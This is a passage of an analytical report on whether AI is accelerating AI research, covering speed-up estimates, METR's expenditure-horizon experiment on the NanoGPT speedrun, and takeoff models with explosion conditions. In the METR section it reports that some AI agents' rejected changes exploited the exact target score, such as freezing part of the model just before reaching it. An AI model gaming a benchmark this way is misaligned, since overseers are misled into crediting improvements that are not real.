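Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration doesn't translate directly into a number, so the table assumes that AI has less than doubled the overall pace of development. It then uses Amdahl's law to calculate the largest share of the work that AI could have sped up, treating each of three Anthropic figures as the true speed-up on that share.

| Speed-up on the affected work | Overall gain if it is 25% of the time | 50% | 75% | 90% | Largest share that keeps the gain below 2 |
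|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 67% |
| 8 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 57% |
| 52 times | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 51% |

A 52-fold speed-up on half of the work would less than double the overall pace, and neither company publishes what share of its working hours AI has sped up.

The fourfold estimate is harder to reconcile with a gain below 2, because researchers were describing their overall output, not a single task. For both to be true, at least a third of a project's duration would have to be something that AI doesn't shorten, such as waiting for a training run. That is plausible. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* followed an AI agent through a roughly ten-week project on designing image-recognition models.

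The 2026 study reports that queues and training took up roughly 90 per cent of that time, and the agent's activity the remaining 10 per cent. An infinitely fast agent would therefore have sped up the project by a factor of only about 1.1. More chips would have shortened the queues, however. The share of time spent waiting was also high partly because the agent was fast, since a person would have needed far longer to do its part.

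Inflated self-reports fit equally well. An overall gain of 1.6 could come from a true fourfold speed-up on half of the work, or a true twofold speed-up on three quarters of it that researchers remember as fourfold. Anthropic cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) separated "speed", the raw difference in how fast people work, from "value", what their team or managers would find valuable. A researcher who finishes many small jobs quickly might truthfully report a large gain in speed and a small one in value.

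A speed-up that began in the spring might also not be visible by July, because new models take months to train. So although the bottleneck argument predicts the gap between task speed-ups and overall pace, the gap can't show that bottlenecks are the cause.

### Picking the low apples

Agents might also stop helping once they have found the improvements within their reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the upper branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. The share still unpicked is

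λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

where λ is the share that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of money. People can reach every apple.

Suppose agents can reach 30 per cent of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money.

| Budget | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone | Found by the best combination |
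|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| 3.4 | 29% | 29% | 37% |
| 7 | 50% | 30% | 56% |
| 20 | 86% | 30% | 88% |

Agents do far better than people on small budgets, match them at a budget of 3.4, and are useless beyond that. Running the agent a second time adds almost nothing, while doubling the spending on people raises their share from 29 to about 50 per cent. The best plan is to spend about 1.35 on agents and the rest on people. This saves about 1.2 units of human spending whatever the total budget, so agents contribute relatively less as a project grows. Once people take over, they make progress at the same proportional rate as before, so each new agent produces a single jump in progress without permanently accelerating it.

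Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, estimate the jump at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and they call their reading of the evidence loose. If one person worked full time on a problem and a new model arrived every four months, a week's worth of improvements from each model would raise the average pace by about 6 per cent, and a month's worth would raise it by 25 per cent.

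The evidence consists mainly of small, real improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to train the model to its target by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said he had missed these changes himself, but he didn't consider them novel research. Google reports that its AlphaEvolve agent made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster.

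The model also explains why a 52-fold gain in Anthropic's test need not carry over to research. Code that nobody has optimised has many easy improvements left, while engineers have already spent years optimising a leading company's training code.

The model may be too pessimistic because it leaves out people who use AI as an assistant and assumes that human discoveries never make new improvements possible for agents. Better models can also do longer tasks. In a version where agents improve their successors, progress sustains itself if each doubling of the length of task that agents can do leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation. But the model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which would make it too optimistic.

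### What one per cent costs

METR (2026) tested this pattern in an experiment on the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than the person for the same money, and above it, less. The idea comes partly from the apple-picking model, so the two are not independent arguments, but the experiment provided new measurements.

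The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the effort involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They spent 142 hours on improvements that totalled 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised its estimates by 58 per cent because it had underestimated those six. The result was about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The whole competition since 2024 took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

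METR then gave six AI models the code of record 78, from March 2026, and had each try to improve it alone. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including the model and the 32 chips it could use for experiments. METR retested each result more than 40 times to separate real gains from chance.

The apparent gains made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows how the horizons of two of the newest models depend on the assumed cost of human work.

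| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumed human cost by a factor of ten changes the horizons by a factor of 60 to 120. The speed-ups don't depend on that assumption, so they are more reliable. At 16 hours of human work for each 1 per cent, they correspond to about 24 and 16 hours, or one or two typical contributions.

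The competition's maintainer judged that about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. He liked GPT-5.5's reworking of how the program loads data, but described the changes overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes exploited the exact target score, for example by freezing part of the model just before the model reached it.

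Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its set-up, which gave agents constant access to many chips, and thinks cheaper experiments would probably not have led to larger speed-ups. Competitors used far less compute. One contributor spent about $3,000 on chips over 18 records, or less than $200 a record, and one of the two said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That is evidence against a tight compute limit in this setting, but it is weak evidence about experiments close in size to a frontier model, because these training runs take under two minutes.

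The test may understate what current AI can do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that it measured only agents working alone. Agents had also already contributed to record 78, so some of the easy gains were gone. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun, and such training would make the models look better than they are. METR discarded runs from an older record because the models appeared to remember later records.

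### Has overall progress sped up?

The results of finished models are another check, because they reflect everything that speeds a company up or slows it down. Observers disagree about the evidence from the first half of 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and argues that Mythos Preview packed about half a year of normal progress into two months, which would be three times the usual pace. But if the next six months were normal, the average over the eight months would be only 1.5 times the usual pace, so one such jump doesn't amount to a sustained doubling. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

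A jump in test scores also isn't proof of faster research, since a company that trains a model with much more compute gets a better model even if its researchers work no faster. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's above-trend gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, though outsiders can't check this. Two METR researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in their model. They don't think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

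## How takeoff conclusions change with the parameters

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Most quantitative forecasts of its speed use some version of the law of motion for algorithmic efficiency, so they differ mainly in their parameter values. Small changes in some of these values determine whether progress keeps speeding up or slows down.

### The explosion conditions

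In the law of motion, dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ, where F is the research effort that experiment compute and labour produce together. Once AI can replace every researcher, labour grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, A. With the stock of chips fixed, the growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(φ−1)·F^λ

Suppose 1 per cent more labour raises research effort by s per cent. A 1 per cent rise in A then changes the growth rate by φ − 1 + λ·s per cent. If φ is below 1, harder ideas pull the growth rate down while extra researchers push it up. Growth keeps speeding up as long as

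φ + λ·s > 1

At today's mix of inputs, s equals 1 − α, where α is compute's weight (Whitfill and Wu write it as γ). As AI labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how s changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | What happens to s as labour grows | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | Falls towards 0 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | Stays at 1 − α | φ + (1 − α)·λ > 1 |
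| σ above 1 | Rises towards 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu, who derive these conditions, consider φ above 1 fairly implausible. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, even without AI. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if σ is below 1.

With φ = 0.2, λ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, an explosion occurs only if σ is above 1. The quantity that must exceed 1 for an explosion is 0.2 when σ is below 1, 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56 when σ equals 1, and 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 when σ is above 1. With φ and λ unchanged, an explosion at σ = 1 would require compute's weight, α, to be below 0.11.

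These conditions describe the long run, which can be very far away. In the example, s starts at 0.4, and growth speeds up only once s exceeds 0.89. At σ = 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, labour has to grow 58-fold relative to compute for s to reach 0.89. At σ = 1.1, it has to grow about 740 billion-fold. A laboratory with σ slightly above 1 would therefore behave like one with σ equal to 1 for as long as anyone could observe it.

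Progress can also accelerate for a while when σ is below 1. With φ = 0.75 and the other numbers unchanged, acceleration requires s to stay above 0.28. At σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), s stays above that level until labour has grown about 16-fold. If automation multiplied labour by 1,000 in one step, the company would pass that point immediately and see a jump in speed followed by a slowdown.

### A large burst without an explosion

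Progress can become much faster without meeting an explosion condition. The table shows research effort relative to today when labour grows and compute does not.

| Compute's weight, α | Labour, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
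| 0.5 | Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2/3 | 10 times | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2/3 | 1,000 times | 2.5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 100,000 times | 2.7 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 2/3 | Unlimited | 2.8 | 7.6 | no ceiling |

Compute's weight matters about as much as ρ over the disputed range. At ρ = −0.2, raising the weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, which is close to the 5.7 ceiling implied by the manufacturing elasticity at equal weights. A sceptic who accepts Davidson's lower value for ρ can therefore still expect modest gains if compute has the weight that AI companies' spending suggests.

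The speeds in the table last only until ideas get harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year before automation, labour jumps 1,000-fold and then grows in step with A, and φ = 0.2, λ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Under these assumptions, none of the three cases meets its explosion condition.

| Software progress, in years at the old pace | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
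| First year after automation | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Second year | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 0, software improves about 640-fold in the first year, which would transform the company's products even though progress is already slowing. At the two negative values of ρ, the company progresses more slowly in the second year than it did before automation. If σ were 2.58 instead, the same formula would reach infinity in about three weeks, a sign that it leaves out limits that would matter long before then.

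### What drives Forethought's forecast of the first year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates the period after full automation. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or to understand what has happened.

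Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1. Each time software doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of

2^(p·(1/r − 1))

where r is the returns to research for labour alone and p is the number of times the pace doubles when labour doubles. With p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. An r above 1 is the same thing as meeting the explosion condition for σ = 1. Their median values correspond to φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and equal weights on compute and labour, so the sum is 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, barely above 1.

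They also assume that software has a limit. As software approaches it, r falls steadily to zero. They run the simulation many times, each time drawing four numbers at random from ranges.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress on the first day | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
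| Doublings of pace for each doubling of labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of r from the 1.4 that Epoch AI found for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also makes models smarter, and raise it again to about 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can't explore ever larger scales, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Each adjustment is a judgement, and r varies about threefold across them.

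The distance to the limit is even more speculative. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10²⁴ calculations, and the first AI able to automate research might take 10²⁸ to train, so matching human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain. Better data and learning rules might add a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. Davidson and Houlden call this parameter a massive remaining uncertainty.

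Davidson and Houlden estimate a 57 per cent chance that the explosion produces at least three years of overall AI progress in one year, and an 18 per cent chance that it produces at least ten. The chances that it produces the same progress in four months are 41 and 12 per cent. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone means six years of software progress.

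The one-year figures depend largely on the speed-up assumed for the first day. Six years of software progress in one year requires software to improve, on average, six times as fast as before. Ten years of overall progress requires a speed-up of 20. In the range that Davidson and Houlden use, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 6 and a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 20. Their simulation, which includes a feedback loop and a limit, produces almost the same numbers. This is partly a coincidence, because some runs accelerate enough to reach the threshold while others slow down and miss it. Feedback matters more over four months. Three years of overall progress in that time requires an average speed-up of 18. The initial jump alone would provide this only 21 per cent of the time, about half the simulated chance.

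The source of the speed-up of 8 therefore matters. Davidson and Houlden collected estimates between 10 and 28 from surveys of researchers, and calculated 15 from their own formula. In that formula, thirty times as many researchers gives a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, after crowding, and thirty times the thinking speed gives 30^0.5, or 5.5. The exponent for speed is higher because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. They chose 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easier improvements.

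Using a median initial speed-up of 8 instead of 15 allows for compute limiting the first jump. After that, the formula uses σ = 1, which does not allow compute to become a tighter bottleneck. If ρ is −0.2 instead, a 900-fold rise in labour lowers s, the response of research effort to more labour, from 0.5 to 0.2. With the other median values unchanged, r is then about 0.5, so progress slows from the first day. A company that started at eight times the old speed would make about two years of AI progress in the first year, compared with four if it kept up that speed. The assumption that σ = 1 therefore affects the chance of a dramatic acceleration much more than the chance of a large burst.

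Davidson and Houlden tested two variations. Allowing time to train each new model hardly changes the results. Having AI assistance grow gradually before full automation raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17 to 32 per cent, but they also chose a higher r and a more distant limit for this version. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers to trust at most one digit of the results.

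### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

Growth can explode in a model where hardware and the wider economy also improve, even if software improvements alone would not be enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats research as a network of fields in which progress in one raises productivity in others, as when better chips make software research easier. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns that arise as ideas get harder to find.

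The condition depends on how many per cent faster each field improves when the level of another rises by 1 per cent. These numbers, one for each pair of fields, form a matrix, and growth explodes if its largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the network amplifies a general improvement in technology.

The calculation is simple for two fields that would each fizzle alone. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how strongly each field's progress feeds back on itself, and let c₁ and c₂ be the effects that each has on the other. Growth explodes if

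c₁·c₂ > (1 − m₁)·(1 − m₂)

Suppose software has m₁ = 0.8 and chip design has m₂ = 0.7. Growth explodes if the product of their effects on each other exceeds (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.7) = 0.06. If each field raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent of progress, the product is 0.09 and growth explodes. If each effect is 0.2 per cent, the product is 0.04 and it doesn't. Moderate links can therefore produce explosive growth in two fields that would each fizzle alone, but these links are even harder to measure than the returns within software. Forethought's estimates for the software, chip-technology and chip-production loops relied on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden that was still unpublished.

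In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. The result depends on software research being fully automated and on its gains spilling over strongly enough into sectors where people still do nearly all the work. If AI could do only nine tenths of software research, the remaining tenth would slow the software progress that drives the feedback loop.

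They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as companies automate further tasks fast enough. Tadepalli found the same requirement for AI research. The result therefore depends on the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business has historically automated 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year. Nobody has measured the pace for the kind of AI research that laboratories do.

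A singularity within six years also implies little about growth in the next one or two. If A grows as (1 − t/6)^(−5), where t is time in years, it reaches infinity after six years. It grows 32-fold in the first three years, compared with 27-fold if it tripled every year, and about 7,800-fold in the first five, compared with 243-fold. This curve is an illustration, not the published simulation, but it shows why people watching the early years could disagree about whether an explosion was under way.

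### How many researchers can work at once

Every model above assumes that enough researchers, given enough compute, can produce progress at any speed. Crowding makes extra researchers less useful in these models, but they always add something. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this assumption can't be right. No number of today's engineers, using any of today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try some improvements before they could find the next.

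Two things limit how much AI research can run in parallel. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but don't make each one shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and avoid repeating them. Trammell calls anything that raises this limit, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, "parallelization technology." A company's useful research input is then the smaller of the number of researchers it has and the number it can use at once.

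Suppose λ is 0.5 and automation multiplies the number of researchers by a million. Under the usual formula, progress becomes 1,000 times faster. If the company can use only 10,000 times as many researchers as before, progress becomes 100 times faster, and adding more researchers doesn't speed it up further until someone finds a better way to coordinate them.

Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly this limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conditions still hold. If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate only once.

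One can approximate this in the law of motion by letting the usable number of researchers grow as A^π. Leaving compute aside, progress accelerates if φ + π·λ is above 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the sum is 1.4 when π is 1. It falls to 1.13 when π is 0.7, which makes the explosion slower, and to 1 when π is about 0.56. Below that, progress slows down even though a conventional model would predict an explosion.

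Historical estimates of r are then less informative. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, this model also rules out an explosion. If they have improved faster, it remains unclear whether an explosion would occur, because in the past companies probably lacked researchers more often than they lacked ways to coordinate them. The data therefore can't show how the coordination limit would change.

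Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to raise the limit a great deal in one step, because copies start with identical knowledge and can share code and records instantly. He also points to gains that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI researchers may become smarter, they won't leave to found competitors, and developers may eventually make their thinking more diverse than a human team's. At present, copies of one model think too much alike, which he regards as a severe limitation.

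The conclusion depends on π, which researchers have hardly studied. One proposal is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, for a fixed period. The period should stay fixed because a longer one would mix the waste from crowding with the growing difficulty of the problem.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

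The other models describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) ask whether current feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They draw AI progress as a diagram in which arrows connect algorithmic efficiency, AI capabilities and the discovery of new algorithms. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which its target rises when its source rises by 1 per cent. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if the strengths of all loops add up to more than 1.

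For example, suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the loop through AI a strength of 0.4. If earlier discoveries also help later ones, with φ = 0.2, the total is 0.6. That is below 1, so progress would fizzle out without more people or chips. Because the elasticities multiply, a low value for either one can stop the loop from sustaining itself.

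The total can be above 1 for a while and then fall below it, which produces what they call a growth spurt. Suppose training needs two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Let u be the share of compute which that process uses. As AI makes it more efficient, u shrinks, so each further improvement matters less to the whole. In their equations, overall efficiency accelerates when

φ₂ + b·u − (1 − u) > 1

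where φ₂ is the effect of past discoveries within that process and b is the strength the loop would have if the process used all the compute. The term −(1 − u) reflects the shrinking share. With φ₂ = 0.2 and a strong loop of b = 3, u has to be above 0.45. If the process starts at half of the compute, the spurt ends after overall efficiency has risen by a tenth. If it starts at nine tenths, overall efficiency rises 5.5-fold before the acceleration stops. An observer in the middle of the second spurt would have good evidence of acceleration and no evidence that it would last.

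Progress could also accelerate only in the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI might then improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimizing code or proving theorems, and slowly at work that is harder to check.

To compare the condition with data, they rewrite it as a product of three numbers:

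returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They set the returns to research to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third number they use 6.5, because a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points when its training compute is multiplied by about 2.7. This assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute does, which the evidence on scale-dependent algorithms gives reason to doubt. The second number then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if moving to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

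Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has grown by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 per cent. This is below the threshold, which would have required research to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

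The 9 per cent is probably too high, because the fourfold figure comes from self-reports and covers only labour. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort and σ is 1, four times the labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point. But the 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year in which AI became useful very quickly. If researchers' productivity doubled within any 4.5 points, the response would have reached the threshold then. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

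The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table substitutes other published estimates of that rate, which the paper lists, and keeps the paper's assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Response needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small scale) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
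| 2.5-fold (pre-training, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls below 0.09 and the conclusion reverses. That combination probably overstates the feedback loop, because the tenfold figure is recent while the growth of research effort comes from earlier years. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute that runs coding models suggests that research effort now grows faster than threefold. The conclusion that AI is not yet accelerating itself therefore depends mainly on the estimate that returns to research are about 1. That estimate is a ratio of two growth rates that outsiders know only roughly.

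The same paper suggests a way to estimate the second number without surveys, and it points to the opposite conclusion. Better AI can substitute for more copies of AI, and older studies imply that one extra index point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers gives the response of research effort. For the response to reach 0.15, the share would have to be about half if the figure is 30 per cent, and practically all of the budget if it is 15 per cent. No company publishes the share, but experiments still appear to take most of the compute. However, the studies behind the 15 to 30 per cent date from before AI agents and come from different tasks and models.

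The threshold also leaves out investment. As AI companies earn more, they buy more chips and data, which strengthens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the simpler version, partly because they expect these economic loops to work more slowly. In another extension, AI makes AI researchers both better and cheaper to run, and the lower cost adds a further loop. They judge this loop weak for now, because agents in METR's expenditure experiment soon gained almost nothing from further spending.

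### One change at a time

In a single model, the disputed assumptions all give totals close to 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates. The first row of the table uses Forethought's median values, φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and equal weights, with σ = 1. Each of the other rows changes only the parameters listed in it.

| Assumption | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's median values | 1.05 | Accelerates |
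| σ below 1, in the long run | 0.75 | Fizzles |
| σ above 1, in the long run | 1.35 | Accelerates |
| Experiments become cheaper as fast as AI researchers do | 1.35 | Accelerates |
| Compute has a weight of two thirds | 0.95 | Fizzles |
| Less crowding (λ = 0.9) | 1.2 | Accelerates |
| Ideas get harder to find slightly faster (φ = 0.65) | 0.95 | Fizzles |
| The number of researchers a company can use grows as A^0.8 | 0.99 | Fizzles slowly |
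| Compute has a weight of two thirds, and chip research joins the loop | 1.1 | Accelerates |

In the last row, chip research has a feedback of 0.5 on itself, and each 1 per cent of progress in either field raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.3 per cent. These values are made up. Chip research feeds back on itself less than in the earlier example of software and chips, and the effects between the two fields are the same as in the version that explodes.

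Totals of 0.99 and 1.05 lead to similar futures for years because the growth rate changes so slowly in both cases, and the size of the first jump determines how much happens. The rows with totals far from 1 are those about whether research effort can keep growing on fixed chips, which depends on σ and on whether experiments come to need less compute.

The parameters also depend on each other. Forethought infers r from the growth of past inputs and outputs, so anyone who gives compute more weight should also reconsider φ, because both have to fit the same history. Ho and Whitfill did this for OpenAI and found returns of only about 0.3 with chips held fixed. Even without that correction, Forethought's median case stops accelerating once compute's weight passes 58 per cent. The lowest weight that Ho and Whitfill calculated from OpenAI's reported spending was 59 per cent.
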